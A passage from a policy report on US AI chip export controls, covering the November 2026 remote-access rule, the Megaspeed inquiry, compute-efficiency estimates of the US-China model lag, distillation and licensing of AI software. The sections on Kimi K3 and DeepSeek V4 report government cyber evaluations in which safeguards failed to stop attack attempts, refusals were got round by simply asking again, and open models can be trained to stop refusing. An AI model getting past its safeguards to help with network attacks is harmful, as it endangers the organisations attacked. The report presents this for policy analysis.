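BIS nevertheless had some power over data centres abroad. Tan points out that it could have attached conditions about renting to the chips' export licences, but the Biden administration chose not to, and until November 2026 the Trump administration didn't either. Tan suggests they held back because renting let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American technology, and left the United States with a threat it could use later. BIS had much less power over data centres inside the United States, because selling chips to a company that operates there is not an export, even if the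 company has a foreign parent.

Congress has tried to give BIS authority over the service itself. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. The House passed a revised version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate's version was still in committee when the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, analysed both the House and Senate versions in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, which dates from June 2026 or later.

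The Senate text would cover access to anything on the Commerce Control List by people and organisations in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea. But it applies only to "infrastructure as a service", the rental of raw computing capacity. IAPS argues that a customer could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software, and recommends covering such platforms too. The House definition appears to extend further, to finished software used over a network, which could give BIS power over access to AI models as well as chips.

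The Cloud Security Act, a narrower bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors say companies need legal clarity before they report their own customers.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the renting of computing power without waiting for a new law. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added section 744.24 to the export regulations. This section requires a licence for chips that will remotely serve companies from China and other embargoed countries, if the exporter knows that a data centre will provide such companies with a "significant" amount of computing power. Officials will judge applications case by case.

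In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape the rule by declining to ask. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) used nearly the same conversion for the Diffusion Rule's national limits. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which lowers the limit to about 330 chips. ByteDance's arrangement in Norway is therefore at least six times the limit and Tencent's in Japan is 45 times, so the limit mostly exempts small customers rather than the deals that prompted the rule.

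When a company has several sites, BIS adds together any that are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities that share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule also applies if a data centre imports chips for local customers and later starts serving a Chinese company above the limit. Whoever holds the chips then needs a licence, even if someone else imported them. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deals contestable.

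The new section, 744.24, is an end-use control, but it applies only to AI chips on the control list, computers that contain them, and the associated software and technology. An exporter can generally ship H100s to Japan without a licence, but needs one after learning that the data centre there will serve Tencent above the limit. H20s fall outside the list entry, so the section wouldn't apply to a data centre full of them, whoever rented it.

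BIS also considers what the computing power is used for. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat. This matters a great deal for ByteDance, whose main product is a recommender system. But the same chips can train a language model, and cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly for privacy. To rely on the exemption, a provider may have to start monitoring use or trust what the customer says.

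The rule's other main change is a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which applies regardless of who will rent the chips. BIS can add countries to this group. It has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the American export control system.

The rule appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, since chips delivered there are not exports. A Chinese company that loses access in Malaysia might therefore turn to an American provider, and the Remote Access Security Act would still be needed to close that gap. However, the United States might prefer Chinese companies to use American providers. Tan notes that American intelligence agencies can legally collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, and that Chinese companies probably favour other countries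 for that reason.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

The Megaspeed case shows how difficult it can be to trace large shipments of chips. The company runs data centres in Southeast Asia and imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from 2023 to November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The remaining 50,000 or so could have gone to China, but an incomplete inventory does not show that they did, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did. Estimates of the size of Megaspeed's business also differ. The hardware in the Bloomberg report was worth at least $4.6 billion, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia.

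Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed in 2024. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) describes what followed, relying mainly on *New York Times* reporting based on unnamed officials. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel reportedly contacted the investigators and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for BIS. Commerce later transferred the case to the Justice Department at that department's request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". By 1 December 2026, no charges or court filings were public, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had confirmed an investigation.

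On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling, sales to Megaspeed and an undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and investors to justify selling chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, spoke of "troubling reports" of diversion and said the committee was looking for facts. These were opening statements, and the committee has made no finding against Nvidia.

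Huang conceded to the senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. But he maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A Justice Department official has also said that the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. The committee authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

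Nvidia says it didn't know about any diversion. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded any letters in which the Commerce Department warned the company. If such letters exist, they could matter more than the number of missing chips, because a company's legal responsibility often depends on what it knew when it made a sale. Section 744.24 also depends on what a company knew, so officials will face similar disputes over data centres and their customers.

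### Can the gaps be closed?

Some gaps come from weak enforcement, and BIS was already struggling before the new rule. Tan cites Government Accountability Office assessments that checking hardware exports alone leaves the bureau "stretched thin". It must now also process licences for five more countries and for data centres around the world. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to BIS's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule that BIS must enforce, and that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called this unprecedented in their experience.

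More inspectors would help most with diversion. Smugglers who move large volumes tend to repeat themselves, and Epoch observes that catching one can reveal years of earlier transactions. It also thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may have reduced smuggling. But checking that chips are where they should be doesn't show who is using them over the network, and host governments have to let the inspectors in.

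Location verification could make some of those visits unnecessary. A chip would answer timed signals from computers at known positions, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough answer shows that the chip is nearby. This could have shown early whether Megaspeed's chips were still in Malaysia. But like an inspection, it shows where a chip is, not which customer is using it, and buyers would have to accept hardware that reports its position to someone else.

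ChinaTalk argues that some kind of "know your customer" scheme for renting computing power, like banks' identity checks, is necessary even if the government decides not to block anyone, because otherwise officials cannot tell how the existing rules are failing. Tan would start with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and audit other customers only when they rent more than a set amount. This would spare most ordinary customers, such as a company that streams films or stores files. Cloud providers would still have to do most of the work of establishing who ultimately owns a customer, and would probably pass on the cost.

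Those costs fall heavily on countries that the United States wants as partners. Tan expects the data centre market in Southeast Asia to exceed $30 billion by 2030, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's AI capacity under five- to seven-year contracts. In Europe, ByteDance's subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to Morales. If BIS refuses a licence for a customer like that, a company in an allied country is the first to lose money. Nscale has since signed large contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic, but a smaller provider might have no one to replace such a customer.

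Opponents of cloud controls warn that such providers will buy Chinese chips instead. That seems unlikely on a large scale soon, because Chinese suppliers have too few AI chips to export. The risk grows as Chinese production increases, and stricter controls give Beijing another reason to expand it. China could also retaliate sooner. When the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, partly in response. The two governments suspended both measures for a year, but China still makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American arms manufacturers need.

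## How far do chip controls hold back AI capability, and for how long?

Since 2023, the best Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months. A shortage of advanced chips probably explains part of that lag, though nobody has measured how much, and the lag could last as long as the shortage does. But the lag is short enough that Chinese developers usually match an American model within a year, and several then publish the weights. Chip controls may therefore help a government stay ahead of a rival without preventing dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available.

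### Better algorithms help leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a model's performance depends on how much a developer spends on computing, how many operations each dollar buys, and how much performance the algorithms get out of each operation. As hardware and algorithms improve, training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

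Lower costs let more developers reach a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. They also let every developer reach a higher level for the same money, which it calls the performance effect. Suppose a large lab, a medium-sized company and a lone researcher each keep the same budget over time. The lab is the first to train a model with some new ability. As costs fall, the company can afford to do the same, and eventually the researcher can too, but by then the lab has moved on to abilities the others still lack.

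A chip control acts like a cut in one developer's budget. The restricted developer eventually reaches each level of capability, but it stays behind because better algorithms help the leader too. Whether this delay is enough depends on the government's goal. In direct competition, such as algorithmic trading, even a slightly better model can be very valuable. But someone who wants to make a toxic agent needs only a sufficiently capable model, and a defender with a better one may not be able to find a cure.

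A lead can also lose its value. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so followers have caught up and nobody gains much from a better digit reader. For general-purpose models, Pilz and colleagues expected the leaders to stay ahead for a while, because the largest developers were increasing their spending faster than everyone else and had stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023.

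### What sixfold yearly gains would mean

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly algorithms improve. They used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then related capability to the number of operations used in training:

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from additional computing, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, the researchers compared large and small models from the same family, which share algorithms and data. k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models of each period. The number of operations needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

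At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now and 2.8 × 10^24 two years from now. The table gives the number of chips needed for each figure, assuming a 90-day training run on H100s that achieve 40% of their top 16-bit speed.

| When training starts | Operations for the same capability | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | about 32,500 |
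| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 5,400 |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 900 |

The last figure is not far above the 760 or so H100s that a foreign data centre can provide to Chinese companies before BIS's November 2026 rule applies. If the estimate is right, then within about two years a limit that now looks tight would allow almost enough computing power to reproduce one of today's 10^26-class models.

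The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The two older Llama families imply yearly gains of four- or fivefold, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their estimate was ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. Their method also assumes that improvements save the same proportion of computing at every scale, which they didn't have enough data to test.

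*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of threefold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 from several studies. At threefold, the two-year figure would be 1.1 × 10^25 operations, four times the table's figure. A policy that depends on chips staying scarce for a particular number of years therefore relies on a number that nobody knows well.

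### What a tenfold shortage costs in time

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how far a chip shortage sets a developer back. A developer that trains with a tenth of the leader's operations, and has equally good algorithms, ends up 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units, lower on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, so this gap is a lag of about eight months. The lag is only two and a half months for a developer with half the leader's computing power, and about seventeen months for one with a hundredth.

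These lags last as long as the ratio does. If the leader's and the follower's computing power grow at the same rate, the follower stays eight months behind indefinitely. If the follower's supply stops growing, it needs almost 16 months to reach the leader's present level through better algorithms alone, and it falls further behind every year after that. So a government can keep a rival behind only by limiting the growth of the rival's chip supply every year, and it must deny the rival most of its chips to set it back by even one year.

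This calculation assumes that the follower learns about new algorithms immediately. It also counts only the computing used to train the final model, which is a small part of what an AI company does with its chips.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world when they appeared. Outside estimates of the number of operations had usually been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

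The statement does not cover every Claude model. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread, that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26.

Under the table's assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations takes three months on 32,500 H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. A large Chinese company could therefore obtain enough chips for such a run, if it knew how to use them as well as Anthropic does. backslashN concludes that plans to govern AI by monitoring large clusters may already be out of date.

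Kaplan's two claims are compatible, because finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing. Researchers test many ideas that fail before the final training run, and a company also needs chips to serve its customers. A chip shortage may therefore limit how many experiments a rival can run more than it limits the size of the rival's best model. The delay would then be longer than the formula suggests, unless the rival can copy what others have discovered.

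### DeepSeek's record

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, became the best-known test of the controls. According to its December 2024 technical report, the company trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. That much computing would cost less than $6 million at rental prices, although the company noted that this excluded research and earlier experiments. DeepSeek's engineers compensated for the H800's reduced link speed by reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips.

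In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and American technology shares fell sharply. Stanford University's AI Index found that R1 briefly matched the best American model that February, according to Business Today (2026). R1 mainly showed how weak the first version of the chip rule had been, since Nvidia could lawfully sell H800s to China until October 2023, though many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed.

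The next major version, V4, caused much less alarm in April 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, judged that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 seemed only about two months behind (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek's own paper puts the lag at three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) points out.

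The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. V4 came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on each of CAISI's three mathematics tests. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of hacking challenges, V4 scored about 32% and GPT-5.5 about 71%. CAISI's figure of eight months is more convincing because developers can prepare a model for public tests, deliberately or not, more easily than for private ones, and because CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results.

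### The test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests of hacking ability.

The first was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack once and averaged about 15 steps in its other nine attempts. The two strongest American models finished it six and seven times.

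In the second test, models had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 on average, while K3 achieved it for none.

K3 was therefore far behind on the hardest work, but it was still dangerous. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once given initial access, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders and included a deliberate route for the attacker, so a well-run company would be a harder target. The testers also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski,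 2026) notes that the public does not get those versions. For an ordinary criminal, a commercial American model may therefore have less of an advantage over K3 than it had in the tests, or may even be less useful than K3.

The test illustrates the access effect. A month earlier, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and it reached step 11 on average. The United States kept a clear lead in July, but a model with an ability recently limited to a few closed models was about to become free to download.

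### How many months behind?

The newest estimate of the lag is also one of the shortest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a leading closed model's score and the first open-weight model to match it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure on 3 December 2026. A week earlier, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs.

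In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. At the time, AISI had not yet tested K3 on the same tasks.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
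| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, spring 2026 | about 8 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models on hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because analysts calculate it differently. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and two models rarely have the same score. An analyst can match the follower to the nearest leading model above or below it, or can draw smooth lines through both sets of scores and measure the distance between them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers smooth lines because matching individual models overstates or understates the lag.

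A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI puts open-weight models four months behind, which corresponds to 8 points on its capability index. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the leading models improved faster than usual in 2026. When the leader speeds up, the lag in months can shrink even though the follower is no closer in ability.

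Percentage gaps are even less informative. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. Every good model scores close to 100% on an easy test, so a small gap may reflect the test more than the models. V4's results in mathematics and hacking show how much the measured gap can vary between tests.

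### Copying a model's abilities without its chips

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, usually through ordinary customer accounts, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer still needs chips, but avoids much of the first developer's trial and error. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because a distilled model's training figures do not include the computing that went into the stronger model.

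On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had already defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States that July, Reuters reported in November. Some prominent American developers in turn build products on Chinese open-weight models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

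People who follow the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up as far as they have. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in its answer. If distillation explains most of the progress, Washington can blame copying instead of gaps in its chip controls, while Chinese companies would rather take credit for their own research.

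The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 did so badly at exploiting software flaws. This is plausible, because the public versions of American models refuse many requests for help with hacking and so provide fewer good answers to copy. But a company with too few chips for long reinforcement learning runs might show the same weakness, so K3's poor results are only weak evidence of distillation.

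Open weights spread abilities even further. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He also estimates that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released K3's weights under a custom licence after the July test. American chip controls may have delayed K3, but they gave the US government no power over whether Moonshot published it.

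AISI points out that developers who publish a model's weights permanently give up the ability to watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, which developers of closed models keep. Users can also train an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests, though they may not need to. When V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again. A full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far.

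For this kind of danger, the lag is useful mainly as time to prepare. Companies with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A delay of four to seven months is long enough to fix many known software flaws, but far too short to replace old equipment in a hospital or power station.

### Slowing China down or pushing it to substitute

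Chinese developers provide some of the best evidence that the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs could devote huge amounts of computing to next-generation research, while serving existing customers took up most of Qwen's. Executives may blame chips to excuse weak results or lobby for looser rules, but their companies also pay for smuggled and rented chips on a large scale, which they would hardly do if chips made little difference.

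Lin's complaint also shows that a chip shortage hurts most when a company runs its models at scale. A company trains a model once, but it needs more chips for every new customer, and more again if customers use the model for long tasks. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for each answer, but demand can grow faster than efficiency improves. A restricted company may be able to build a good model and still struggle to sell it widely, earn money from it, or run thousands of copies on its own research. Benchmark scores do not measure any of this, so the lag in the table probably understates how much the controls hurt Chinese companies.

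Evidence also suggests that the shortage pushes companies to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek's work on the H800 is the clearest example, because its engineers were solving a problem that the American rule had created. Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese firms generally as taking a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, but it used advertised prices, which a company can set low to win customers. American labs with more chips can also use the methods that Chinese developers publish, so efficiency alone does not close the gap.

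Replacing American chips with Chinese ones could matter more in the long run. Huawei's growing output and Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports are consistent with Carrick Flynn's warning in 2020 that chip controls would push China to build its own industry. But the Chinese government had already made domestic chips a national goal in its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015, seven years before the American controls. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, while the restrictions on chipmaking equipment made it harder for Huawei to supply them. Nobody can yet tell which effect will be larger by 2030.

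### The missing comparison

To know what the controls achieved, researchers would have to know how good Chinese models would have been without them. The first controls took effect in October 2022, but Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, so it cannot show whether the lag grew or shrank when the controls began. The controls have changed almost every year since. Chinese companies offset them with stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips. The effect of a rule may also appear only years later, when older chips wear out or become too slow.

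Countries that face no such controls make poor comparisons, because they differ from China in money, talent and ambition. Individual companies are little better as comparisons. Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford, yet Raschka finds that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo is 177 days behind the leading closed models, nearly twice as far as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have chosen not to publish its best work, but the gap still suggests that not every lag should be attributed to a shortage of chips.

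The calculation for a tenfold shortage gave a lag of about eight months, close to what CAISI and Epoch AI measured. This is only weak evidence that chips explain the gap, because nobody outside the companies knows the actual ratio of computing power used for training, and distillation could be masking the effect of a larger shortage.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that depends on the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. If the homegrown part is large, Chinese companies could keep advancing and catch up within months. If much of their progress comes from American models, they would slow down too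 once there were no better models to copy. A measured lag of seven months is consistent with either.

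## When does sharing a model, dataset or algorithm require a licence?

Most AI models, datasets and algorithms can leave a country without a licence. For a chip, an exporter can usually find the answer on a datasheet. For software and data there is seldom a number to calculate, so the exporter has to work through four questions in order:

1. Is the item already public, or is it basic research? If so, it is generally exempt.
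2. Does a control list name it? If so, it needs a licence for the destinations that the rules specify.
3. Is it software "specially designed or modified" for something on a list, or technology "required" for that thing's controlled performance? If so, it also needs a licence.
4. Does the exporter know that the item is meant for a forbidden use, or has the government told the exporter so? If so, a catch-all control applies even though the item is on no list.

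If the answer to all four questions is no, neither the item nor its intended use requires a licence, though the Entity List and similar rules about buyers may still apply.

### Public information and basic research

The first question settles most cases in AI. According to Brockmann's 2026 SIPRI paper, the exemption generally covers software and technology in the public domain, and software that anyone can buy from a retailer without restrictions. It also covers basic scientific research, which the international regimes define as work that seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and isn't mainly aimed at a practical goal. A study of why neural networks learn would usually qualify, but a project to track drones probably wouldn't.

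American law instead exempts research whose results the researchers intend and are free to publish. A university project with a practical aim can therefore qualify, unless a sponsor has the right to withhold the results.

The definition of public information varies even within one country. BIS treats information as published if the public can get it and pass it on without restriction, and posting it on a public website is enough. The State Department, which licenses exports of arms and related technical data, recognises only certain channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research of a kind usually made public. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* (2025) points out that the same information can therefore be exempt under one set of American rules and not the other.

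Open-weight models usually meet BIS's test for published material, though one whose licence forbids users to pass the files on might not. Datasets need more care, because a labelled collection of public photographs isn't itself public until it is released, and the labels may be the part a weapons designer would want.

Under these rules, a developer may need a licence to send unpublished weights to one foreign partner but not to publish the same weights for everyone. The usual justification is that controlling widely available information would be futile and would restrict research and public debate. This is convincing for material that has been public for years, but less so for a powerful model on the day before its release, when a government could still stop it from spreading.

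### Software and technology for a listed item

Few AI products appear on export control lists. Weinstein and Wolf mention one American entry, 4A004, which covers certain computers, including "neural computers". But the definition concerns hardware built to imitate neurons, so an ordinary AI model running on ordinary chips doesn't meet it. AI more often needs a licence because it is connected with something else on a list, such as a missile or sonar.

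Software needs a licence if someone specially designed or modified it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Such software might give the item a particular function or let it reach a particular level of performance. Brockmann notes that some governments interpret "specially designed" more strictly than others. The American definition first covers software with properties that are peculiarly responsible for the performance described in the list. It then excludes software that the developer made for general use, or for both listed and unlisted products, if documents from the time of development show this.

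Technology means specific information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. It can be technical assistance or technical data, such as blueprints, models, formulae and tables. Technology needs a licence only if it is "required", meaning that it is responsible for a listed item reaching the level of performance that puts that item on the list.

In an example from the American regulations, a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Production methods A, B and C can get it only to 399, so they are not "required". Adding methods D and E brings the product to 400, so D and E are "required" and need a licence.

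A weapon may depend on a basic learning algorithm, but so do many other products. Brockmann concludes that in most cases such an algorithm wouldn't be "required", even if the finished model needed a licence. Trained weights and labelled data are more likely to meet that test. Weights can count as either software or technology, so an exporter should check them against both definitions.

### How a model's purpose becomes visible

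A licensing officer can't learn much about a model's purpose from a file of weights. Brockmann suggests looking instead at how the developer made the model. Developers set a goal for the model, collect and prepare data, choose a learning method and the categories into which the model will sort its inputs, and then train it. The evidence of purpose tends to grow over the course of these steps.

Raw aerial photographs could be useful to a farmer, a mapmaker or an air force. If a developer keeps only the infrared images, labels every armoured vehicle by type, and adds copies altered with artificial smoke, each choice makes a civilian purpose less likely. The labels show the distinctions the model is trained to make, such as between types of tank rather than between tanks and tractors, and training encodes those distinctions in its weights. An exporter or official can use a record of these choices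 to judge whether the data or the model gives a listed weapon its controlled abilities. Brockmann would also use it to judge whether adding the model to a system creates a high potential for human rights abuses.

This works best for narrow models made to order. It works badly for models that learn from huge collections of unlabelled data, as large language models do in their first stage of training, because there are no labels to indicate a purpose. Off-the-shelf models with many uses are also difficult, since a customer can still put one into a weapon. Brockmann offers the approach as an aid to ordinary classification, and accepts that export controls could not cover every widely applicable model and dataset without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

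Developers could also exploit the test, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under a chip threshold. A company could train a model for a broad market, keep documents that prove this was its purpose, and let the customer make the final adjustments for military use.

### When a catch-all applies

An unlisted item can still need a licence under catch-all controls, which depend on its destination and use. According to Brockmann, these controls generally cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the systems that deliver them, as well as military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. EU law defines military end use roughly as building an item into listed military equipment, or using it to develop, produce or maintain such equipment, so software for an army's canteen does not count.

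The exporter's knowledge triggers a catch-all, and the American "high probability" standard applies here as it does to data centres. BIS also expects exporters to look for "red flags" (abnormal circumstances in a transaction, such as a customer who can't explain what a product is for) and to resolve any suspicion before they ship. In the EU, an exporter who is aware of a forbidden use must tell the national authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

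When BIS knows more than the exporter, it can impose a licence requirement, either orally or by letter. Weinstein and Wolf give the example of a foreign company that plans to pass an American AI model to another firm abroad. If BIS thinks the model might help someone develop a missile, it can require a licence and would probably refuse to grant one.

### One image-recognition model in three versions

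Suppose a company trains a model to recognise cars, dogs and other everyday things in photographs, and publishes the weights for anyone to download and share. The weights need no licence because they are public. If the company had kept them private, it would probably still not need a licence, because the model is not on any control list, nobody designed it for a listed item, and the company does not know of any forbidden use.

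A second company trains the model further for a particular guided missile, using infrared images of armoured vehicles, labelled by type and taken from the angles at which the missile's camera would see them. Sharing this version requires a licence because it isn't public and the company has modified it for a weapon on the munitions list. Sharing the labelled images probably requires one too if they are what enables the missile to pick out its target. The original learning algorithm can still be shared without a licence.

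In the United States, the State Department, not BIS, would handle this version. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* explains that classification under its rules depends on whether the AI enhances combat capability or supports a system on the munitions list. Under the same rules, helping to train or integrate a model can also count as a "defense service", which needs its own authorisation.

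In the third version, the first company sells an unpublished copy of the general model to an army in a country under a UN arms embargo, and the army says it will build the model into a reconnaissance drone. The company hasn't changed the model for military use, so neither the list nor the "specially designed" test covers it. The catch-all still covers it because the company knows what the army intends.

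| Version | Public? | Listed by name? | Specially designed or required? | Catch-all? | Licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, open weights | Yes | No | No | Not usually | No |
| Trained for a listed missile | No | No | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| General model, private copy for an embargoed army | No | No | No | Yes, if the seller knows or has been told | Yes |

The army could instead download the public version and get nearly the same model without asking anyone. Under American law, BIS's regulations don't cover published software, so the catch-all on items wouldn't apply to the download. An engineer who then helped the army fit the model to the drone might still need a licence for that help.

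### Attempts to put AI itself on a list

Governments have tried to avoid these questions by describing AI in the list itself. In January 2020, BIS created a temporary entry, 0D521, for software that trains neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada. To meet the description, the software had to do four things:

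- give the user a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object in the imagery;
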